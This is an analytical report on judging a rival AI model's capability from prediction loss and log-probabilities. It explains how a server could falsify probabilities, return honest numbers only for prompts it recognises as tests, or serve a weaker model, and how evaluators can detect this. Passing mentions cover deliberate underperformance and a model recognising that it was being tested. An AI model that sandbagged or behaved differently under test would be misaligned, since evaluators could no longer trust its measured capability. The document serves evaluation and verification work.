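None of these studies tested a server that falsified its probabilities, so nobody knows how often an alarm based on underconfidence would be wrong. Such an alarm would justify the more direct test of counting how often the server emits each answer.

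## Average prediction loss as a measure of overall capability

Loss can be calculated on any text that the server can score, whereas the methods described so far need questions with known answers. Loss measures how well the model predicts that kind of writing. It has attracted wide attention since late 2026, when OpenAI proposed that AI companies use it to decide how fast to proceed.

### From log-probabilities to bits per byte

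For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the loss and the perplexity are

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.40 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, so the loss is their average, 2.61 nats per token (nats are the units for natural logarithms). The perplexity is e^2.61, or 13.6, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. Some companies publish the "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

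A loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. A model whose vocabulary cuts text into short pieces makes more predictions, and each one is easier. Here are two models scored on the same million bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 312,500 |
| Total loss on the text (nats) | 500,000 | 562,500 |
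| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but predicts the text worse. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the loss by the average number of bytes per token, $b$, and converting nats to bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b \ln 2}$$

The figure also measures how well each model's predictions could compress the text. A compression program using model A's predictions could shrink the million bytes to about 90,000 without losing any information, while one using model B's would need about 101,000.

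Bits per byte can be used to compare different models on the same text, but not to compare scores on different texts. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8 and most English letters take one, so the same model can score very differently on a document and its translation.

### OpenAI's proposal and the faster fall of 2026

Companies measure loss throughout training but had rarely published it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), did so on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

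机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, summarises the case for loss, which is that one number covers a broad range of abilities and doesn't max out as exam scores do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

OpenAI published its base models' losses on a fixed, held-out set of code from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November has a loss of 0.732. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

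Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an independent evaluator. They left out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.761 to 0.70 at the slower rate and about five months at the faster rate.

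The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a new vocabulary it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. That would make the early decline steeper and the ratio smaller, but it wouldn't affect the fall since February unless the vocabulary changed again.

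Another worry is that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found little sign of this in models with public weights, where losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix rose and fell together.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company may then have fixed its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. If so, much of the steep fall in loss is a one-time catch-up, and an outsider who extrapolated from it would overestimate future progress. This explanation fits the timing of OpenAI's releases, but gw offers it only as the default hypothesis.

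### The abilities that loss misses

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He calls loss an excellent research tool and considers it a much better guide to capability than training compute, because algorithms have improved so quickly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold California and New York use to define a frontier model. An evaluator who estimated their strength from training compute alone would have underrated them.

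But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's main objection is that much of the recent progress came from it. The table combines OpenAI's losses with two capability scores. One is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The other is the public index with its confidence intervals, from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

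| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 18 points higher on the public index. The best models' scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals more than a year of progress that doesn't show up in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1 or o3 but is weaker than both. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. The public index agrees closely with Anthropic's version, so the comparison doesn't depend on Anthropic's testing of a competitor.

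GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, but GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher on the public index. A foreign government that tracked OpenAI by loss alone would have concluded that the company made almost no progress between 2023 and late 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

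Average prediction loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of text it didn't write, without a chance to reason first. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to write out useful reasoning before it answers. This can break a hard problem into easy steps without improving the model's predictions of a newspaper article or someone else's code.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December in which METR researchers use a similar idea to explain why two capability indices, Epoch's and METR's own, show no sudden acceleration in early 2026 to match the fall in loss. The researchers suggest that models differ both in loss and in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. Both indices let a model produce any amount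 of output, so progress in using tokens could have raised scores while loss barely moved. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews this type of publication less thoroughly than its reports.

If it is right, loss should be a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that lower base-model perplexity improves unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation between the two. A government might care about this ability itself, because a model that can plan without writing the plan down is harder to monitor.

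Ivanov estimated how much capability changes while loss stays the same. The sample was 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov scored their base models on text newer than any of their training data, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted

$$\text{index score} \approx c_0 - c_1 L + 6.9\,t,$$

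where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the post-trained model's release date in years, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are fitted constants. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved.

Ivanov's formula is the closest existing example of what an evaluator would want to do, and it suggests that loss is informative when combined with a date. But the date stands in for the average quality of post-training at the time, and a rival may be ahead of or behind that average. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart with nearly equal losses. The formula would predict a gap of about 6 points between them on the public index, but the actual gap is 18. OpenAI had switched to reasoning models in between, whereas Ivanov's sample contained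 only reasoning models. An evaluator relying on the formula would also miss the next change of that size.

A limit on loss could make the problem worse. Kaplan argues that it would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a flaw in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to misbehave. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less, with the misbehaviour score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. Whatever the effect on safety, a rival bound by such a limit would have good reason to seek improvements that loss doesn't measure.

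### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

Loss can also rank base models wrongly, with no reinforcement learning involved. It rewards confidence as well as accuracy, and Veličković and colleagues worked out how the two trade off. They consider a model that makes two-way choices, is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and always gives its chosen option the same probability $c$. Its loss is

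$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 is more accurate but has a higher average loss, 0.70 nats, because each mistake adds 4.6 nats to the total. At that confidence, it would need to be right more than 89% of the time to have the lower loss.

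Their other result concerns a task in which a model must copy a long string of zeros and ones exactly. They assume greedy decoding and a standard type of Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Suppose the model can confidently copy the beginning of some endless string, however long that beginning is. They prove that for every sufficiently long beginning, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, even though its average loss on the two is almost the same. If the model copies the beginnings with complete certainty, its average loss on the strings it gets wrong approaches zero as they get longer.

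The proof works because a small change in a very long input hardly changes the model's output. After a thousand zeros, the model responds to a final 1 as if it were another 0. It then gets one token badly wrong, but this barely raises the average loss. If 999 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the last has 0.001, the average loss per token is only 0.008. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

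The theorem shows that such failures must exist, but not that they are common in ordinary text. The team therefore also tracked checkpoints of a model as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Choosing a checkpoint by its loss gave the wrong one mainly when the test data differed from the training data. An evaluator testing a foreign model is likely to use test data that differs in this way, because it doesn't know what the model was trained on.

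### Scoring a foreign model on secret text

A rival could announce its own losses, as the two American companies did. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The best Claude model on sale, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761. If these losses were directly comparable, Claude would be a far better predictor, but the two models score 179.4 and 176.4 on Anthropic's index. Even part of that 3-point gap may come from testing Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's model at its public ones.

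Handing one company's test set to the other wouldn't fully solve this. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase, and a model trained on other parts of that codebase would be better at predicting its function names and style. The comparison would favour OpenAI even if nobody had cheated. Patel and Han (2026) faced the general problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they trained models on text collections from different years. They judged that loss on a fixed dataset was not a fair way to compare models with different training data, so they used exam questions instead.

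The evaluator therefore has to choose the text and score both models on it. A varied collection reduces the advantage that either model gets from its training data. An American evaluator testing a Chinese model would include Chinese and English, code and prose, and several technical subjects, and report a separate result for each. Ivanov's results support using a varied collection, since losses on broad mixes of text agreed closely while those on individual datasets sometimes didn't. The text should also be written by people, since text written by a domestic model would probably favour that model.

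The test text must also be new to the rival's model. A model that memorised a document during training predicts it almost perfectly, whatever its abilities. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 on new text, but a tenth of the test collection consists of documents it memorised, on which its loss is 0.05. Its average loss is then 1.8, which is 10% lower. For comparison, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 16% between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

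Unpublished text avoids this, and governments have plenty of it. The evaluator can also use public text as a check. If the rival's model beats the domestic one by 0.08 bits per byte on old public documents but only matches it on new secret ones of the same kind, memorisation probably explains the difference. However, each document works properly only once, because the test exposes it to the rival, and it must be one the government can safely disclose.

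Estimating average loss takes a modest amount of text. If the negative log-probability varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, 100,000 tokens give a standard error of about 0.006 nats. The true error would be somewhat larger because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but scoring both models on the same text and comparing them passage by passage would reduce it again. Scoring 100,000 tokens takes a few dozen requests on a server that scores supplied text, but would take 100,000 requests with the token-by-token workaround.

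Top-20 access is a more serious problem, because the loss depends heavily on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Suppose 3% of the text's tokens fall outside the list. If each has a probability of 0.001, together they add 0.21 to the loss, and if each has a probability of 0.00001, they add 0.35. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart, and the difference between them is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluator could count only the listed tokens, but this would favor weaker models by leaving out their worst predictions.

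The base model is the right one to score, but the evaluator will usually have only the post-trained version. Post-training tends to raise loss on ordinary text, partly by making the model overconfident, so the measured loss is probably an upper limit on the base model's. A low loss is good evidence that the rival has a strong base model, but a high loss could result from a weak base model or heavy post-training.

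Rescaling the probabilities can remove some of the overconfidence. In the two-way example above, dividing the second model's logits by about 2.6 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.85 and its loss from 0.70 to 0.42, which ranks it ahead of the less accurate model. An evaluator with probabilities for the full vocabulary could choose the best divisor on one half of the text and apply it to the other half. The evaluator could also measure how much post-training raised the loss of models whose base and post-trained weights are both public, and use that range to estimate the loss of the rival's base model.

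Average prediction loss is a poor measure of capability if the rival has deliberately built a model that predicts text badly. Kaplan's second objection to limits on loss is that a developer could raise its model's loss at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, or adding a second training objective, can raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A state that wanted to look behind could do the same, and its server would still be reporting the model's real probabilities.

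Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. An evaluator who looked at individual token scores would spot this trick at once, since a few tokens would account for most of the loss. A change in the training schedule that made every prediction slightly worse would be much harder to distinguish from a weaker model.

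## How a server can report false probabilities and what sampling can catch

A rival can make its model look weak without changing the model, by changing the probabilities that the server reports. An evaluator can repeat a prompt to estimate how often the server emits a token, called the served probability, and compare that with the reported probability. The evaluator can't use prompting to check the model probability, which is computed from the weights, because prompting shows only what the server returns.

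The table lists the main kinds of false report. In most of the examples, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 and "no" 0.10.

| False report | What the server does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tempering | Flattens or sharpens all the probabilities with an undisclosed temperature | 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Added noise | Adds a random error to each number | "Yes" gets 0.84 on one request and 0.93 on the next |
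| Truncation or rounding | Hides unlikely tokens or drops digits | A token with a probability of 0.004 gets 0.00 |
| Another model's numbers | Writes the text with one model and takes the numbers from a second | "Yes" gets 0.60, the weaker model's probability |
| Honesty only under test | Returns real numbers only for prompts it recognises as tests | "Yes" gets 0.90 on a published question and 0.75 on a new one |

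### Why altered numbers are common

A customer can send a model many inputs and train a cheaper copy on the responses, and researchers have long altered the reported probabilities to prevent this. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) studied the problem in image classifiers, which give each image a probability for every possible label. Earlier defences rounded the probabilities, hid all but the top few or flattened them. They were largely ineffective, because a copy trained on the top label alone was often almost as good as one trained on the full probabilities.

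Their own defence shifts the probabilities in the direction that would most mislead the copy's training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it cut the accuracy of one kind of copy from 87% to 36% and lowered the original classifier's accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. One version of the defence never changes the top label, but a copier could largely defeat it by ignoring the probabilities and training on the labels. An evaluator who distrusts a server's probabilities can likewise go back to counting answers, but loses most of what the probabilities added. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) gives the shortened lists of probabilities from OpenAI and AI21 as examples of this family of defences in commercial language models.

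Shortening the list does nothing to stop a customer from training on the text itself. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, therefore changed the probabilities from which the server draws each token:

$$p'(y) \propto \exp\!\Big(\frac{\log p(y)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\Big)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ estimates how much training on token $y$ would harm a copy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. In one experiment, the original model stayed 70% accurate while writing text that left a copy worse than it had been before training. Raising the temperature could also harm the copy, but only by cutting the original model's accuracy to 20%.

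This defence makes the served probability differ from the model probability. If the server also reports the altered probabilities, they will match its text and the evaluator will see no inconsistency. The operator can choose the strength of the change, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three levels, with $\lambda$ set to 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent as well as accurate, which would make such a change harder to spot by reading. A rival could say, perhaps truthfully, that it altered the numbers to protect against copying.

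Ordinary software can also make the reported and served probabilities differ. By default, vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, returns log-probabilities calculated before any temperature or penalty is applied, according to its user guide. If the raw probabilities of two options are 0.75 and 0.25 and the operator samples at a temperature of 0.6, the server reports 0.75 for an option it emits 86% of the time. The operator can choose to report the adjusted probabilities instead, so an evaluator needs to know which setting the server uses. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) also allows for the possibility that an API rescales the probabilities of the tokens it displays so that they add up to 1. If five displayed tokens have a total probability of 0.80, rescaling increases each reported probability by a quarter.

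Honestly reported probabilities also vary between identical requests, because servers process many customers' requests together and spread them over different chips, which slightly changes the arithmetic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities fluctuated around an average over two weeks. An evaluator should therefore average several reported values before making comparisons.

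Averaging also reduces noise that a server adds independently to each response. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-probability, the average of 100 responses to the same prompt has a standard error of 0.03. But a server could compute the noise from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same false number. Averaging wouldn't help, and the evaluator would have to compare the reported probabilities with how often the tokens appear in sampled text.

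### Tempering and how to reverse it

Tempering with a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. The square roots of 0.90 and 0.10 are 0.949 and 0.316, which become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. As with any single temperature, the order of the options stays the same. If the model is right 90% of the time when it gives an option 0.90, its average loss on these questions is 0.33 nats, but the tempered probabilities raise it to 0.40.

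The effect of flattening on near-misses depends on how many other tokens there are. With only two options, flattening makes a miss look closer, because a right answer with a probability of 0.10 gets 0.25. A real vocabulary has many unlikely tokens, and flattening moves probability to them. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.40, a wrong answer has 0.50, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.10 equally. A temperature of only 1.2 reduces the two answers' reported probabilities to 0.23 and 0.28. At a temperature of 2 they fall to 0.006 and 0.007, and the near-miss almost disappears. Real models don't spread the remainder so evenly, so the effect is smaller.

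An evaluator who gets probabilities for the full vocabulary can reverse this. If $q_i$ is the reported probability of token $i$, raising every probability to a power $s$ and rescaling gives

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{q_i^{\,s}}{\sum_j q_j^{\,s}}.$$

With $s = 2$, the reported 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.5625 and 0.0625, and rescaling these to sum to 1 recovers 0.90 and 0.10. The evaluator can find $s$ without knowing the temperature by trying many values on its own text and keeping the one with the lowest loss, as it would to correct an overconfident model.

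This works because a tempered probability is proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$, so raising it to the power $s$ gives a value proportional to $p_i^{s/T}$. As $s$ varies over all positive numbers, the resulting distributions form the same set whatever $T$ was. The lowest loss in the set is therefore also the same, so the rival gains nothing from tempering.

The best $s$ may not equal $T$. If the model is overconfident and predicts best at a temperature of 1.25, an evaluator given probabilities tempered at $T = 2$ will choose an $s$ of 1.6. This gives the model's loss at its best temperature, not its original loss, so the evaluator should also rescale the domestic model's probabilities by its own best $s$ before comparing the two.

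A server can evade the correction by varying the temperature. If it flattens the probabilities only in its answers about chemistry, the evaluator can fit a separate $s$ for each subject, though this requires more test text. But no single $s$ fits if the server picks a new temperature at random for every token. The correction also can't undo antidistillation sampling, because that method's penalty differs from token to token.

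To recover the original probabilities, the evaluator also needs the reported probabilities for the full vocabulary. Suppose the server returns only the emitted token's probability, 0.75, and the evaluator knows that the temperature was 2. If one other token had the remaining 0.25, the original probability was 0.90. If 1,000 tokens shared it equally, the original was 0.9999. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases using only the emitted token's probability. Top-20 access is better, since multiplying the gaps between the listed log-probabilities by the temperature restores the original gaps. But the original probabilities still depend on how the remaining probability was divided among the unlisted tokens.

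### The frequency test

If a server reports false probabilities but doesn't alter its text, an evaluator can detect this by sending the same prompt many times and comparing how often each token appears with its reported probability. The server must sample at a known temperature without a top-p cut, or an honest report could fail this test.

If the reported probability is $q$ and the served one is $p$, the expected gap reaches three standard errors after about

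$$n = \frac{9\,q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

draws. A gap of that size would occur by chance in about 0.3% of honest reports. At this $n$, though, a false report has only about an even chance of crossing the threshold, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. The last column gives the number of draws needed to catch it 90% of the time.

| Reported probability | Served probability | Draws for an expected gap of three standard errors | Draws for a 90% chance of detection |
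|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 75 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 18 billion | 30 billion |

The first two tests are cheap. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and collected about 326,000 responses for $34. At that average price, 1,800 draws would cost about 20 cents. The third test is impractical, since 18 billion draws would take almost six years at 100 requests a second and would check only one token after one prompt. Sampling is therefore least able to check the log-probabilities that most help an evaluator estimate rare behaviours. A server could report a probability of one in a billion for a token that it emits once in a million draws, and 10,000 draws would almost certainly fail to expose the false report.

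Ranking many probabilities takes fewer draws per prompt than measuring a single one. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated next-token probabilities for OLMo-7B, a model with public weights, from at most 16 draws per prompt. Across many prompts, the estimates ranked the texts in much the same order as the true log-probabilities did. An evaluator could compare rankings in this way to notice a server reporting probabilities from an unrelated model, even with too few draws on any single prompt to prove it.

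In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared token counts with reported probabilities on commercial servers running DeepSeek's published models. They sent each server 600 one-token requests spread over 12 prompts and used the counts to estimate how far its answers diverged from those of DeepSeek's own API. Three of the servers also returned log-probabilities, which gave a second estimate of the same divergence.

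| Server | Divergence from text counts | Divergence from reported log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.308 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.171 |

The two estimates correlated at 0.97 across prompts and servers, after adjusting for differences between prompts. This is weak evidence about the industry because it covers only three servers, but it shows that the comparison works on real services. Wu and colleagues use the reported numbers only as a consistency check, because the provider controls them.

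### Testing without repeating a prompt

The evaluator can also run the frequency test on ordinary text. At each position, it records the reported probability of the most likely token and whether the server emitted that token. Where the reported probability was about 0.75, the server should have emitted the top token about 75% of the time. If it did so 90% of the time, the expected gap over 75 positions would again be three standard errors, and each position could come from a different prompt. Unlike the calibration checks described earlier, this test doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

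With the full vocabulary, a single score can cover every position. Wu and colleagues use one that compares the surprise at the emitted token $y_t$ with the average surprise that the distribution predicts:

$$e_t = -\log q_t(y_t) - H(q_t), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

They take $q_t$ from a trusted server, but an evaluator could use the suspect server's own report. If the text comes from the reported distribution, $e_t$ averages zero. In the example where the server reports true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 as 0.75 and 0.25, the average surprise of the emitted tokens under the reported probabilities is 0.40 nats. The expected surprise if the report were true is 0.56, so the score averages −0.16. A server could still keep the average at zero with a false report that makes some tokens too probable and others too improbable. Checking each level of probability separately would make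 this harder.

Pooling positions matters because small errors multiply over a long text. Suppose a server understates every token's probability by 1%. Over 300 tokens, the reported probability of the whole text is 20 times too low. If a typical token has a probability of 0.90, detecting the error at one position would take about 11,000 draws. Because the errors are all understatements, the same total spread over all 300 positions, or about 36 draws at each, would be enough to detect them together.

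Pooling also makes some rare outputs easier to check. A nine-token answer in which each token has a probability of 0.1 has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, but an evaluator who can supply the beginning of an answer can test each token separately. If the server reported 0.1 for a token it emitted 20% of the time, about 80 draws would be enough to expect a gap of three standard errors between the observed rate and the reported probability. This doesn't work if a single token has a one-in-a-billion probability.

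Scores for a supplied text are easier to falsify, because the server receives the whole text before it reports any numbers. It could assign a probability of 0.99 to every token the evaluator wrote and look like an excellent predictor. The evaluator can test for this by submitting several versions that differ at a single token. If the server gives Paris 0.6, Lyon 0.5 and Rome 0.4 after the same words, the total is 1.5, but real probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The slow token-by-token workaround also prevents this, because the server must report its probabilities before it has the next token.

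An understated score is harder to detect with supplied texts. Reported probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three tokens are consistent with each other, because other tokens could account for the remaining 0.4. The evaluator would have to sample repeatedly from the same prefix and count how often each token appears. Those counts would provide little information about the least probable tokens, which affect the loss most.

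### Servers that recognise a test

Sending one prompt 1,800 times is conspicuous, so a server could detect the repetition and return the true probabilities for that prompt only. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that matches incoming prompts against known tests, answers any matches with the genuine model, including its real log-probabilities, and uses a cheaper model for everything else. Any fixed list of questions is open to this attack once the provider knows the list, so keeping it secret helps only until the evaluator sends the questions.

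Fresh, ordinary-looking prompts make it harder for a server to recognize a test. Bruckner suggests using the many possible phrasings of everyday questions, and the pooled test above needs no repeated prompts. A server can also reduce its risk of getting caught by falsifying only some responses. Cai and colleagues tested a method that compares text from two models, using Llama models with 70 billion parameters and copies that stored their weights less precisely. When the copy wrote only 20% of the answers, the method raised an alarm no more often than it would for an honest provider.

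An evaluator might also send some prompts under another name. If a company sells the model to the public, an ordinary customer account can provide numbers to compare with those from the official inspection. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how well such control questions work in audits of whether a classifier treats two groups equally. If the provider falsifies $m$ of $n$ answers, and the auditor includes $k$ control questions that each escape recognition with probability $q$, then

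$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\Big)^k.$$

If the provider falsifies 10% of answers and $q$ is 0.8, the chance of detection is 34% with five control questions and 81% with 20. If the provider recognises every control question, $q$ and the chance of detection are both zero.

Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding from the provider which questions the auditor checks. The provider answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers, then the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read a random subset without revealing which answers it read. In one of their examples, the provider answers 2,000 questions and the auditor reads 400. To pass reliably, the provider has to falsify answers across the whole set, so it is more likely to alter a control question. An evaluator could apply the same idea to log-probabilities, but only with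 the rival's cooperation. The evaluator would also need control questions with known answers, which are hard to get if the model has no ordinary customers.

Repeated measurements can show that a server has changed its behaviour partway through an evaluation. Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial services this way, requesting the log-probabilities of one token every hour. In over four months they found 37 suspected changes across 189 model endpoints. At GPT-4.1's prices, the method would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint. A server could evade it by storing its old numbers and returning them whenever it receives the monitoring prompt. The method would also miss a server that falsified its numbers in the same way from the first day, because it detects only changes.

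### A weaker model served consistently

The tests above look for disagreement between a server's text and its reported log-probabilities, or between its responses to different prompts. A rival can avoid both kinds of disagreement by serving a weaker model in place of its stronger one and reporting the weaker model's real log-probabilities. The argument that no test of the outputs can expose this substitution has four premises.

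1. The evaluator's only evidence is what the server returns in response to its prompts.
2. The rival can run a weaker model for every prompt the evaluator sends, and take both the text and the numbers from it.
3. Another country could honestly have this weaker model as its best, and run it on an identical server.
4. Both servers would return any given response to any given prompt with the same probability, even if the evaluator chose each prompt after reading the earlier responses.

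A test is a rule that turns the responses into a verdict. Since the responses have the same distribution in both cases, so do the verdicts:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{hidden stronger model}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest weaker model})$$

A test that flagged the deceptive rival 90% of the time would also flag the honest country 90% of the time. More prompts, full-vocabulary access and better statistics don't change this, because the two servers' outputs would still match.

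StreamLake's results illustrate the problem, though nothing suggests that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its text and its log-probabilities gave nearly the same divergence, so comparing the two would have raised little suspicion. Wu and colleagues needed DeepSeek's own server as a reference to see that StreamLake's answers differed from DeepSeek's. An evaluator has no such reference for a rival's secret model.

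Bruckner points out that a provider who matched a model's probabilities on every possible prompt would in effect be running that model. This reassures a customer who wants the model they paid for, but it should worry an evaluator, because the rival can easily and convincingly imitate a weaker model by running one. A model can also deliberately underperform, in which case even accurately reported probabilities reflect the weakened behaviour.

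A developer could also make its model look weak by applying a temperature to both the text and the reported probabilities, though this would be cruder than serving an older model. It would pass the frequency test, but an evaluator with full-vocabulary access could rescale the probabilities and recover most of the lost performance. Rescaling an older model's probabilities would not recover the newer model's performance, and most developers have an older model they could serve.

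Faking strength in generated text is harder than hiding it. If a server solves new problems that the evaluator's experts find difficult, something behind it can solve them, although it might be another company's model or a team of people. Good answers therefore establish a lower bound on the capability available to the rival, but poor answers don't establish an upper bound. A server can, however, inflate the probabilities it reports for supplied text without having the capability they suggest.

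The argument holds unless one of its premises is false. The first would be false if the evaluator had other evidence, such as a leaked document, a product that requires the stronger model, or proof from recomputation or trusted hardware of which weights produced the numbers. The second would be false if the rival had to offer the stronger model to paying customers and couldn't tell the evaluator's accounts from theirs. Tests of the logits' mathematical structure can reveal some facts about the model behind the server, but if that model really is the weaker one, they will reveal only facts about the weaker one.

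## What logits reveal about the identity and size of the model

An evaluator who collects enough log-probabilities from a server can work out some facts about how the model is built, because the design of language models limits which lists of numbers they can produce. The evaluator can find the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its size. They can also find the number format of its logits, whether it descends from a known model, and whether it has changed since the last test.

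### Why logits fill only a small subspace

Just before it computes the logits, a model summarises the text so far in a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden vector, $h$. The width is $d$. The final layer then multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token:

$$z = W h$$

The hidden vector depends on the prompt, but $W$ is always the same. For example, a model with a width of 2 and four tokens might have the rows (3, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 0) in $W$. If the hidden vector is (0.6, 0.8), the logits are 1.8, 0.8, 2.6 and 0. If it is (0.8, −0.6), they are 2.4, −0.6, 1.8 and 0. For any prompt, the third logit is the sum of the first two and the fourth is 0, so only two of the four numbers the server reports can vary freely.

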